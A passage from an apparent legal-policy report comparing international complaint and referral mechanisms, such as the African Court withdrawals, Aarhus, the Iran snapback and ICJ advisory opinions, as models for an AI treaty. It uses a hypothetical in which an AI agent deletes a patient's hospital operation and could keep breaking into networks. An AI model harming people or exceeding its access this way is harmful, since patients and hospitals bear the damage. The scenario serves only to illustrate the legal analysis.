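When Europeans began planning a human rights court in the late 1940s, critics predicted that individuals would flood it with frivolous cases and exploit it for political ends. The planners therefore proposed a commission to screen petitions first, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 11* (1994). The governments that adopted the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950 kept the commission, but let each member state choose whether to allow individuals to petition it and, separately, whether to accept the court's jurisdiction. Even when a state had accepted both, only the commission or a state could refer a case to the court.

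States were slow to accept individual petitions. The United Kingdom allowed them from 1966 and France from 1981, and every party did by 1990. The commission registered 404 applications in 1981 and 2,037 in 1993, and a case took more than five years on average to reach a final decision. Protocol 11, an amending treaty that took effect in November 1998, replaced the commission and the old court with one permanent court and required every party to accept individual petitions.

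The British government still thought that petition should be optional and renewable, but it told Parliament in April 1994 that it would accept the compulsory version so that the wider reform could go ahead (Hansard, 1994). By then it had been subject to petitions for 28 years and knew roughly how much of a burden they were. A government joining an AI treaty would not have that experience.

Since 1998, a European government that wants to stop people petitioning against it has had to leave the whole European Convention on Human Rights. Only Russia has left in that time, after the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine.

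### Withdrawals from the African Court

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, in Arusha, Tanzania, gives binding judgments on human rights complaints. Of the African Union's 55 members, 34 have ratified the protocol that created it. Under Article 34(6) of the protocol, the Court may receive a petition from a person or a non-governmental organisation (NGO) only if the respondent state has made a separate declaration as well as ratifying the protocol. An NGO also needs observer status with the African Commission, an older body that issues recommendations.

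Twelve states have made the declaration, and five of them have withdrawn it. The dates and cases below come from Amnesty International's *20 Years of the African Court* (2026) and Tardzenyuy's *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power* (2026).

| State | Notice of withdrawal | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | February 2016 | Exiles in South Africa sued in July 2015. Rwandan courts had convicted one of them of genocide. |
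| Tanzania | November 2019 | Tanzania had faced more cases and more adverse rulings than any other state, many of them over unfair criminal trials. |
| Benin | March 2020 | In November 2019 the Court awarded a businessman, Sébastien Ajavon, its highest compensation ever. In February 2020 it halted a transfer of land in a dispute between another businessman and a bank. |
| Côte d'Ivoire | April 2020 | Six days earlier, the Court had suspended arrest warrants against Guillaume Soro, a presidential candidate, and others. |
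| Tunisia | March 2025 | The Court had ruled against presidential decrees that suspended parliament's powers and dismissed judges. |

Seven declarations remained in July 2026: those of Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi, Mali and Niger. The number could fall again. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the West African regional bloc in January 2025, which cut their citizens off from its court. In June 2026 they gave notice that they would leave the International Criminal Court, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026). Tanzania may restore its declaration. A deputy minister confirmed that the government had begun internal discussions on doing so, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania now moves to rejoin continental court* (2026).

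The protocol does not mention withdrawing a declaration. In 2016 the Court held that Rwanda could withdraw its declaration because making it had been optional, but that the withdrawal would take effect only after a year and would not end pending cases. Amnesty International disputes that the declaration is optional, since Article 34(6) provides that a state "shall" make it. Most parties have never made one, so few governments seem to read it as a duty.

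Other routes to the Court have not made up for the loss. People with complaints against Tunisia can still go to the African Commission, which can refer cases to the Court. But the Commission has referred only three, the last in 2013, and only one state has ever sued another before the Court. The first four states to withdraw had accounted for about 85% of the Court's litigation, according to Adjolohoun (2020).

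Tardzenyuy blames the ease of reversing optional access, which lets a government leave as soon as a ruling harms its interests. He does not object to optional access itself, since Europe also began with it. He adds that judges may soften their rulings to keep other states from leaving. This is hard to prove, and the Court still ruled against Tunisia's president in 2022, after four states had left.

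One of the Court's judgments resembles the patient's case. In 2006 a contractor dumped toxic waste around Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire, from the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura. Three human rights organisations sued Côte d'Ivoire before the Court in 2016, but could not sue Trafigura there. The withdrawal of 2020 did not stop the case because they had already filed it. In 2023 the Court held the state responsible for failing to protect people's health and environment.

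### Complaints to the Aarhus committee

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public rights to environmental information, to a say in environmental decisions and to a hearing in court. Most of its parties are European or Central Asian states, along with the EU. At their first meeting, in October 2002, the parties set up a Compliance Committee (UNECE's *Report of the Compliance Committee* (2005)). Any member of the public can send it a "communication" alleging that a party has broken the convention. The sender does not have to be a victim or live in the country concerned.

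A party can refuse such communications for up to four years, but only if it gives notice during its first year. No government appears to have used this opt-out. Aarhus therefore admits individuals by default, whereas the African Court hears them only if the government concerned has opted in.

The committee's independent experts publish findings and recommendations, then submit them to a meeting of all the parties for endorsement. The parties can caution a government or suspend its rights under the convention. Neither the parties nor the committee can award damages.

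The procedure can change the law, but slowly. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, complained in 2008 that NGOs could hardly ever challenge EU decisions in the EU's courts. ClientEarth's *Aarhus Compliance Committee finds the EU in violation* reports that the committee agreed in draft findings of June 2016. The EU would not endorse the findings at the parties' 2017 meeting, and it amended the relevant regulation only in 2021.

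Endorsement is the weak point, because the parties usually decide by consensus and the party being criticised takes part in the decision. The EU blocked endorsement of a later finding, which concerned challenges to state aid, although it also began studying how to comply (McGlone, in *State aids and access to justice*). Before the parties' meeting in November 2025, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed putting off any finding that had arrived less than nine or twelve months earlier.

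Bringing a complaint can also be dangerous. Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an NGO, while it had cases pending before the committee. The parties to the convention could not reach a compromise with Belarus in 2021, so they adopted a decision against it by a three-quarters majority, according to the Council of the EU (2021). Belarus left the convention the following year.

A committee of this kind would suit a complaint that Estria never published the safety tests an AI treaty required. Norland residents could file the complaint before anyone was harmed. The committee would be of little use to the patient, who needs compensation.

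### How the filters would apply

Suppose Estria and Norland are both parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. The patient wants to complain about the agent that deleted her operation. A campaigner in Norland has suffered no harm, but she believes that Estria's next model could shut down hospitals and that Estria is doing too little to prevent it.

**Victim status.** Article 34 of the convention lets a person, NGO or group apply if they claim to be the victim of a violation. The patient qualifies if she can show that the deletion affected her own treatment. The campaigner probably does not, because the court refuses complaints made on behalf of the public. It makes exceptions for people who face a real risk of serious harm, such as a prisoner about to be extradited to a country where he may suffer inhuman treatment. It also lets people challenge secret surveillance without proving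 that anyone watched them, since the secrecy would otherwise prevent any challenge. The campaigner could use the surveillance argument if Estria kept its safety tests secret, but she would still have to explain how the model threatened her in particular. In 1997 the court rejected a complaint by people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that it exposed them to a serious, specific and imminent danger.

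A campaigner might have a better chance of being heard by claiming through an association. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), four older Swiss women and their association complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court found that none of the four was affected severely enough to count as a victim, but it let the association sue for its members and others at risk. To bring such a claim, an association must be lawfully established, work to protect people's rights against the effects of climate change and be genuinely able to represent those affected. It does not have to show that any one member is a victim.

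The judges tied this exception to the special features of climate change, so an AI safety group could not count on it. The group could argue that a catastrophic AI accident also threatens everyone at once, and that no individual would qualify as a victim until it was too late. Estria could reply that the Swiss case rested on decades of agreed science and on national emissions figures, and that nothing comparable exists for the danger from an unreleased model. The African Court would be easier for such a group to use, because a recognised NGO can file there without being a victim.

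**Location.** Being abroad is a serious obstacle for the patient, because the convention generally protects people within the respondent state's jurisdiction, which usually means on its territory. In *Duarte Agostinho*, decided on the same day as the Swiss case, six young Portuguese people complained about the emissions of Portugal and 32 other states. The court rejected the claims against the other 32 because the applicants were not within their jurisdiction, even though the emissions affected them. In 2023 the court had taken a wider view, letting two people living abroad complain about British interception of their communications because the interception took place in the United Kingdom. But British officials carried out that interception themselves, so damage in Norland caused by a private company's agent looks more like the emissions case.

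The patient could therefore bring a complaint against her own government, as the organisations did in the *Probo Koala* case. She would argue that Norland let its hospitals depend on certain systems without requiring the hospitals to secure them. That avoids the problem of territory, but the international body would not examine Estria's failure to supervise the developer.

**Local remedies.** Individuals, too, must try the respondent's courts first, even if they live abroad. On 13 November 2026, after seven years, the African Court dismissed a claim against Benin by four relatives of Sébastien Ajavon, whose bank accounts the authorities had seized. They lived in Paris as political refugees, but the judges held that they could have used civil claims and procedures for contesting seizures in Benin and had not tried, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Pourquoi la CADHP a déclaré irrecevable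 une requête de 4 proches d'Ajavon* (2026).

In 2021, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the same rule to a complaint by sixteen children from several countries about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The committee accepted that a state can be responsible for harm that emissions from its territory cause to children abroad, which is a more generous position than the European court's. It still dismissed the case because the children had not first gone to the five countries' courts.

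The patient would therefore have to sue in Estria's courts before bringing a claim against Estria to the international body, unless she could show that those courts offered no effective remedy, for instance because a statute protected AI developers from such claims. Cost alone would rarely excuse her, though a refusal of legal aid might help her argument. The campaigner would also have to go to court first, perhaps by asking Estrian judges to review the regulator's approval of the model. If they dismissed her case because she had suffered no harm, she would at least have met the requirement to try the national courts.

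**Time limits.** Since February 2022, applicants to the European court have had four months from the final national decision to file. The African Court requires filing within a reasonable time and considers the applicant's circumstances. If no effective remedy exists, the European period runs from the harmful act or from when the applicant learned of it. That could help the patient if the hospital first blamed a software fault and discovered the agent's role a year later. The campaigner complains of a continuing failure, so in principle the time limit does not start until the failure ends.

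### Compensation for millions of people

A single faulty AI system could injure far more people than a court could hear individually. States have dealt with claims on that scale before, and they excluded most individuals from the hearings.

After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable in 1991 for the direct losses and set up the UN Compensation Commission to pay claims for them. Individuals could not file their own claims, so nearly 100 governments collected claims from their residents and companies and submitted them in batches. UN agencies filed for people who had no government to act for them, including many Palestinians. The commission received about 2.7 million claims totalling $352.5 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, using money from a levy on Iraqi oil exports, and made the last payment in January 2022.

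It managed this partly by not holding individual hearings on the smaller claims. A person who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait could receive a fixed $2,500, or $4,000 if they made no other claim, on simple proof of departure. Staff checked the claims by computer against travel records. For larger losses, panels examined evidence of the amount. An AI scheme could similarly pay a fixed sum to every patient whose appointment the agent deleted and require detailed proof only from those whose health suffered.

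The Security Council had already held Iraq responsible, so the commission did not have to decide that question, and it could pay claims from Iraq's oil money. An AI scheme could not expect the Council to assign responsibility or secure funds if the respondent were the United States or China, since each could veto the resolution.

Iran and the United States created the Iran–US Claims Tribunal in The Hague by agreement in January 1981, as part of the settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. It hears claims by nationals of one country against the government of the other, mainly over debts, contracts and loss of property. People and companies presented claims of 250,000 dollars or more themselves, and their governments presented smaller claims for them.

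The tribunal received about 1,000 large claims and 2,800 small ones. Companies with large claims chose their own lawyers and argued their own cases, and American claimants won more than 2.5 billion dollars in all. The tribunal heard only a few of the small claims. In 1990 the two governments settled the rest for a lump sum of 105 million dollars, which an American commission then divided among the claimants. The small claimants avoided the cost of a hearing in The Hague, but they waited nine years and had no say in the settlement amount.

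Awards to Americans were unusually secure because Iran had put 1 billion dollars of its previously frozen assets into an account to pay them. The settlement also barred the hostages from claiming for their captivity, so the people with the gravest injuries got nothing from the tribunal. An AI agreement that covered only contracts and property would likewise let the hospital group claim but not the patient.

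Claims over the deleted appointments could be divided in a similar way. The hospital group could bring its own claim for the cost of rebuilding its systems, and Norland could file a single claim for thousands of patients. The treaty should let patients file for themselves if Norland refused, because a government that had approved the agent might not want to draw attention to it.

### Unions against clothing brands

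None of these bodies hears claims against a company. Garment unions gained the right to bring such claims through a contract made after the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with a group of clothing brands, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. The brands promised to make their suppliers repair unsafe factories by set deadlines and to ensure that the suppliers could afford the repairs. They also agreed to binding arbitration, with awards enforceable under the New York Convention.

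Under the procedure, a complaint went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and brand representatives, and either side could then go to arbitration. In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI filed two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that two brands, whose names remain confidential, had neither got their suppliers to finish repairs on time nor helped pay for them. The brands objected that the committee had never decided the complaints. In September 2017 the arbitrators held that the unions could proceed because the committee had considered the complaints and deadlocked.

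Both brands then settled, one in December 2017 and the other a month later. The second agreed to pay 2.3 million dollars, of which 2 million went to repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund for workers. The arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the Accord.

The workers were not parties and could not have filed cases themselves, so they depended on unions with the money and expertise to do so. An agreement between AI developers and a federation of hospitals or patient groups could work the same way without a treaty. But the brands signed amid intense public anger, and they needed Bangladeshi suppliers whose factories their customers had just seen on the news. Developers would probably agree to answer such claims only under comparable pressure or as a condition of their licences. The agreement's drafters should also avoid sending disputes first to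 an evenly split committee, or set a date after which either side can go to arbitration without the committee's decision.

### Caseload, motives and withdrawal

The argument for direct access is that governments often have reasons not to act. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, for example. Victims can also reveal facts that two governments would prefer to keep between themselves. In the African Court's first twenty years, individuals and NGOs brought nearly all the cases. The judges found at least one violation in 105 of the 147 cases they decided on the merits, according to Amnesty International. This suggests that most claims that passed the filters had substance.

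Europe's governments already feared in 1949 that there would be too many cases to handle, and they were partly right. The European court had more than 150,000 applications pending in 2011. The Aarhus committee handles far fewer cases, but Landmark Chambers' *The Compliance Committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies* calls it overworked and its delays unacceptable.

Better screening helped the European court reduce its backlog, which had fallen to about 60,000 applications by the end of 2024. Under Protocol 14, in force since 2010, a single judge can reject a plainly inadmissible application. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the protocol, the drafters believed the reform had to preserve any alleged victim's right to apply. An AI tribunal could go further by deciding one test case and applying the result to other users harmed by the same fault, since they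 would all need the same finding about the developer. It could also award fixed sums for small losses.

Some people may also be unable to bring claims even when the rules allow them to. Women make up less than 3% of the applicants in cases the African Court has examined, and in 2025 the court granted legal aid in only 4 of the 52 applications it reviewed. If individuals have no money for lawyers and technical experts, an AI tribunal might hear mostly from hospitals and companies.

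Governments also complain that litigants use courts for political campaigns, which was Tunisia's stated reason for leaving the African Court. AI disputes would also involve commercial motives. A developer could pay for complaints about a rival's model, or a foreign government could encourage them in order to obtain the model's test records. Courts can reject applications that abuse the procedure. A tribunal could also require claimants to disclose who is paying them, and its judges could examine sensitive records in private. But a claimant with mixed motives can still have a true claim. The organisations in the *Probo Koala* case wanted to change how states deal with polluting companies, but the waste had still made people ill.

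The withdrawals are harder to answer, because they have left people worse off than before. A tribunal that upholds a complaint about a country's powerful AI programme may lose its authority over that country within a year. Drafters could copy Protocol 11 and make the right to petition part of membership, so that a government could end it only by giving up the treaty's other benefits. As at the WTO, those benefits would have to be worth keeping, and some states might not join. The United States and China have accepted neither an international human rights court nor the individual complaint procedures of the UN's human rights treaties. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights does take petitions against the United States, but it can only make recommendations.

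The Aarhus formula requires less of a government. An AI treaty could allow complaints from the public unless a state opted out when it joined, and the opt-out could lapse after four years. The first complaints could lead only to findings, not damages. The United States and China might still opt out or not join. But if the treaty allowed no later opt-out and required a long notice period for leaving, a state that accepted those terms could not end access soon after losing a case.

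## Referral by councils, prosecutors, secretariats and the United Nations

Norland's government might never complain about the deleted hospital appointments, and the patient might not be able to afford a case. Some treaties avoid this problem by letting an institution start the process, such as a prosecutor, a secretariat, a governing board or a UN organ. But this does not always overcome an unwilling respondent, because the institution, or the body that receives its referral, must still have been given power over that respondent.

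### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which sits in The Hague but is separate from the ICJ, tries individuals, not states or companies, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. None of these crimes is specific to AI. An engineer whose AI agent deletes hospital appointments by mistake has committed none of them. A commander who used an AI system to attack a hospital in wartime might have committed a war crime, but the charge would concern the attack, regardless of the software. The ICC is relevant here because its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, clearly separates who may refer a matter from whom the court may try.

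Article 13 provides three ways to bring a matter to the court:

1. A member state refers a situation, meaning a set of events such as a war, without having to name a suspect.
2. The UN Security Council refers a situation, using its powers to deal with threats to peace.
3. The prosecutor opens an investigation on his or her own initiative, with permission from a panel of judges.

When a member state or the prosecutor starts the process at the International Criminal Court, Article 12 of the Rome Statute requires that the alleged crime took place on a member's territory or that the suspect is a member's national. A non-member state can also accept the court's jurisdiction over particular events, as Ukraine did in 2014 and 2015, before it joined. These conditions do not apply when the Security Council refers a situation.

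If the crime took place in a member state, the suspect's own government therefore cannot prevent a trial by not joining the court. Kaul, in *Preconditions to the Exercise of Jurisdiction*, traces how negotiators in Rome reached this compromise. Germany wanted the court to be able to try these crimes wherever they occurred. South Korea wanted to require a link to any one of four states, including the victim's, and the United States wanted to require the consent of the suspect's own state. The United States never joined, and in 2025 it imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

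The territorial condition can be met even when a crime begins outside a member state. Myanmar is not a member of the ICC, but Bangladesh is. In 2018 the judges held that the court could examine the deportation of the Rohingya from Myanmar because that crime was completed in Bangladesh.

An AI treaty could use the same idea against companies, though probably not against states. Norland can already regulate or prosecute a foreign company for harm it causes in Norland, so in principle Norland could transfer that power to a tribunal without Estria's consent. Norland has no similar power over Estria itself, because states are generally immune from each other's courts. Even a ruling against the company would have little effect if the company kept its assets in Estria and Estrian judges refused to enforce the ruling.

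The Security Council has referred two situations to the ICC, Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Neither Sudan nor Libya had joined the court, but both were members of the UN, whose Charter obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions. The referrals therefore relied on a much older and more general consent. The court first issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president, in 2009, but he has never appeared before it. The Council left the ICC's members to pay for both investigations. When France proposed a referral of Syria in 2014, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it.

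The International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* (1998) sets tighter rules for aggression than for other crimes. When a state or the prosecutor starts the case, the court cannot try aggression committed by nationals of states outside the ICC or on those states' territory. These limits do not apply when the Security Council refers the case. Drafters of an AI treaty could also vary jurisdiction according to who brings the case, for instance by letting an inspectorate refer any suspected breach but requiring the respondent's specific consent when another government makes the accusation.

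### What the Security Council can do with a dispute

Under Article 35 of the UN Charter, Norland could bring its dispute with Estria to the Security Council without Estria's agreement, but getting the Council to act is harder. A binding decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution on Gaza Ceasefire*, 2025). The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but permanent members have rarely done so, and the rule does not apply to sanctions or other enforcement measures.

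The Council can also recommend that the parties go to the ICJ, as it did in 1947 in the dispute that became the *Corfu Channel* case. The United Kingdom argued that the recommendation was enough to give the Court jurisdiction over Albania. The Court did not need to decide this point because it found that Albania had accepted its jurisdiction in a letter. Seven judges added that a recommendation could not replace consent. If the Council recommended that Norland and Estria go to the ICJ, Estria could still refuse.

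The Council therefore offers a route that does not require the respondent's consent to the particular case, unless the respondent has a veto.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto the return of sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so the negotiators arranged for the Council to vote on whether to *continue* the relief. If that resolution failed, for lack of votes or because of a veto, the old sanctions would return automatically. Diplomats call this "snapback". It changes the default, much as the WTO does by setting up a panel unless every member objects.

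The stages below come from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which includes the deal as an annex, and from the resolution's text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A participant complains to the Joint Commission, where all the participants sit | 15 days, longer if everyone agrees |
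| Foreign ministers consider the complaint, or a three-member advisory board gives a non-binding opinion, or both | 15 days; the ministers can agree to take longer |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | Up to 5 days |
| The complaining participant notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance" | No fixed limit |
| A Council member submits a draft resolution to continue the relief; if nobody does, the Council's president must | 10 days from notification for members to act |
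| The Council votes; without a resolution, sanctions return | 30 days from notification |

Without an agreed extension, a complaint could restore the sanctions in about 65 days. The complaining state only had to believe that Iran had broken the deal, and no judge or arbitrator had to confirm it. That state could stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem was resolved.

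France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). No member had submitted a draft resolution by 8 September, so South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced one. On 19 September it received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also won only four votes. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT), according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

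It is still disputed whether the sanctions legally returned. The letters listed in the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) show three main disagreements.

The first question is who could complain. Iran argued, and Russia agreed, that the three European governments had not kept their own promises under the deal and so could not invoke its penalties. The United States met a similar objection in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States claimed "a fixed right to initiate snapback" because the resolution still named it as a participant. Most Council members rejected the claim, although the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) points out that the deal has no withdrawal clause and that the Council never changed the United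 States' status as a participant. The Europeans had a better case in 2025 because they had never left the deal.

Iran and Russia also said that the Europeans had skipped the earlier stages. The Europeans had opened a formal complaint in January 2020, but the first stage never concluded. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that the deadline for that stage was extended indefinitely in February. The deal requires a complaining participant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust these steps. The binding part of the resolution requires only a notification, and "encourages" the participants to use the deal's procedures first. On that wording the Europeans have the stronger argument, but the text would have been much safer if the drafters had put the same condition in both the deal and the resolution, or in neither.

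The last disagreement is over whether the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, as scheduled. China, Iran and Russia say that it did, and that this took the whole subject off the Council's agenda. But paragraph 9 rules out that expiry if the sanctions had already returned, so this argument depends on the other two.

No court has ruled on any of this, because the drafters gave no court the power to do so. Russia and China have instead used the votes that snapback did not take away. In March 2026 they objected even to holding a Council meeting on the sanctions and lost the procedural vote 11 to 2, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. By September the committee meant to oversee the sanctions still had no chair and could not work. Russia and China had rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed for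 a monitoring panel, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain maintains that every state must still apply the sanctions, but the Council now has no panel to report on states that don't.

An AI treaty could copy the device by granting members a benefit, such as access to advanced chips, that lapsed after a complaint unless the members voted to keep it. The Iranian case suggests that drafters should also make the monitoring automatic, with a budget and staff that no single member can block. Getting the largest AI powers to agree would be harder than it was in 2015, because the permanent members then gave up a future veto over sanctions on Iran, whereas the United States and China would each have to give up a veto over penalties on itself. The Council also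 declared that the Iran deal set no precedent for any other state.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a procedure for members that do not meet their obligations. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can begin in three ways.

Another party can send the secretariat a written complaint with supporting information. The secretariat forwards it to the accused party within two weeks, and that party has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require. The secretariat must send the file to the ten-party Implementation Committee within six months of receiving the complaint.

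The secretariat can also act on its own initiative. If it notices a possible breach while preparing its reports, it asks the party for an explanation. If the party does not reply within three months, or the matter remains unresolved, the secretariat reports it to all the parties and informs the committee.

Finally, a party can report itself if it has tried in good faith and cannot comply. This can be worthwhile because the parties may respond with help as well as criticism. The committee also exchanges information with the fund that pays to help poorer countries switch to safer chemicals. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not stop producing the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the deadline. The committee treated this as a self-report, and the parties then restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals over its objection. The Global Environment Facility, an international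 fund, helped to pay for closing Russia's plants. Russia ended production in 2000, several years late.

The accused party does not have to consent to each case, since it accepted the procedure by belonging to the protocol. In return, the committee has modest powers. It looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations, on which all the parties then decide. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A committee member involved in a case may not help draft or adopt the recommendations, which avoids part of the problem that the Aarhus parties have had with the EU. Another state that wants a binding judgment must use a separate dispute article, which allows a case to go to the ICJ or to arbitration only if both states have accepted that route.

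Governments have seldom, if ever, accused each other under the procedure. Most cases start from the figures that countries report each year, which show a missed target without anyone making an accusation. The procedure's weak point is that these figures can be wrong. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China's official figures had not shown it.

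The procedure would suit an AI treaty that required governments to report large training runs or serious incidents. The secretariat could ask Estria about a missing report even if Norland did not want to raise the matter. The procedure would be too slow for an agent that was still breaking into networks, since the committee normally meets twice a year and a complaint can take six months to reach it. An AI treaty would also need some equivalent of air samples, such as records of chip sales or electricity use, because a government hiding a training run would leave it out of its reports.

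### Inspectors as referrers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a technical body with its own inspectors. Its Statute directs its 35-state board to report breaches of inspection obligations to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The inspectors can find things that a complaining government could not easily prove. In Iran, for example, they found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared.

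They spent years asking Iran to explain the traces, and on 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Article XII.C of the Statute says the board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board put off the report in September and November 2025 and again in March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act.

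By then the inspectors had also lost much of their information. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, starting the day after the finding, and Iran has since refused inspectors access to those sites. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access impossible, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Its president said later that month that Iran would accept verification under a wider diplomatic agreement. An inspectorate that depends on a government's permission can lose its access just when a dispute becomes serious.

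Members also have financial leverage. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and a technical body that depended this heavily on one member would hesitate to accuse it. An AI inspectorate would probably need American funding and would certainly need access to American companies' test results and server logs. Those companies could also hire away the inspectorate's best staff.

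Drafters could reduce the dependence, though not remove it, by fixing contributions for several years at a time and letting the head of the inspectorate refer a case directly. The 2015 resolution on Iran offers a model for direct referral. It asked the IAEA's Director General to report concerns about the deal to the board and the Security Council in parallel, at any time, so that a divided board could not hold up the warning. Technical staff are still better placed to establish that a developer skipped a required test than to decide what its government owes to anyone. Deciding that requires a body with authority over the government, which a direct referral does not create.

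### Asking the ICJ for an advisory opinion

The General Assembly can put a question to the ICJ that no state could bring as a case. Article 96 of the Charter lets the Assembly and the Security Council request an advisory opinion on any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies can do so if the Assembly authorises them, but only about their own activities. In 1996 the Court refused the World Health Organization's request for an opinion on whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, because the organisation's work was health, not the legality of weapons. The same day it answered a similar question from the Assembly. The Court could refuse questions from an AI agency on the same grounds if the agency's mandate were narrow.

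No state has to consent to an advisory opinion, because the opinion goes to the institution that asked for it and binds nobody. The International Court of Justice can still decline to answer if doing so would amount to settling a dispute that one state had refused to submit, but it has kept this exception very narrow. Mauritius could not sue the United Kingdom over the Chagos Islands, because the British declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes with other members of the Commonwealth. In 2017 Mauritius persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the Court about the islands instead. The United Kingdom objected that the question was really a bilateral dispute, but in 2019 the Court treated it as one about decolonisation and found the British administration unlawful. The United Kingdom at first disregarded the opinion, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty.

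The Assembly acts by majority vote, so the state concerned has no veto. In December 2024 it asked the International Court of Justice about Israel's duties towards UN agencies and other organisations working in the Palestinian territories. The vote was 137 to 12, with Israel and the United States among those against, according to Human Rights Voices' *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024), an advocacy group's record. The Assembly asked for an answer with "the utmost urgency", and the Court answered in ten months.

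### The climate opinion and a possible question on AI

The closest model for AI is the opinion on climate change. Law students from Pacific island countries began campaigning for it in 2019. Vanuatu took up the idea and built a core group of 17 supporting countries, according to UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court’s opinion* (2023). The Assembly adopted the request by consensus on 29 March 2023. The Assembly asked what international law requires states to do to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm.

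In its unanimous answer of 23 July 2025, the Court held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty exists under customary law as well as the climate treaties, so a state that leaves a treaty is still bound by it. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. It must then end the breach, and may owe compensation if there is a sufficiently direct and certain link between its conduct and the damage.

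The judges did not find that any particular state had broken the law or say how much any country must cut its emissions or pay. An island state that wants compensation still needs a court with jurisdiction over the country it blames, which depends on that country's consent. In 2026 a group of states including Vanuatu, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a draft resolution in the General Assembly to follow up the opinion (UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2026)), but this is a political step and does not replace consent.

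No UN organ appears to have asked the Court about frontier AI, and no government appears to have sponsored a draft question, although academics or campaigners may have suggested one. A question modelled on the climate change request might read: "What must states do under international law to prevent significant cross-border harm from AI systems that companies develop or run on their territory, and what are the consequences if they fail?"

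An answer could help Norland a good deal, because the Court could define the supervision the law requires even if the United States and China opposed the request. National judges could then use that definition in cases that never reach an international body. Norland would not have to name Estria, so it could join a large group of sponsors and attract less retaliation than it would by suing.

The Court might say little, because AI has no equivalent of the climate treaties and governments disagree about how far the general duty applies online. It might confirm that a duty exists and leave its content to future treaties, or it might describe a weak duty that developers' home states could cite in their defence. Sponsors also have to word the question carefully. In 2008 Serbia had the Assembly ask whether Kosovo's declaration of independence complied with international law. The Court replied in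 2010 that the declaration had not violated international law, but did not address whether Kosovo was a state, because the Assembly had not asked about that.

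## Draft AI treaties that send disputes to a council of states

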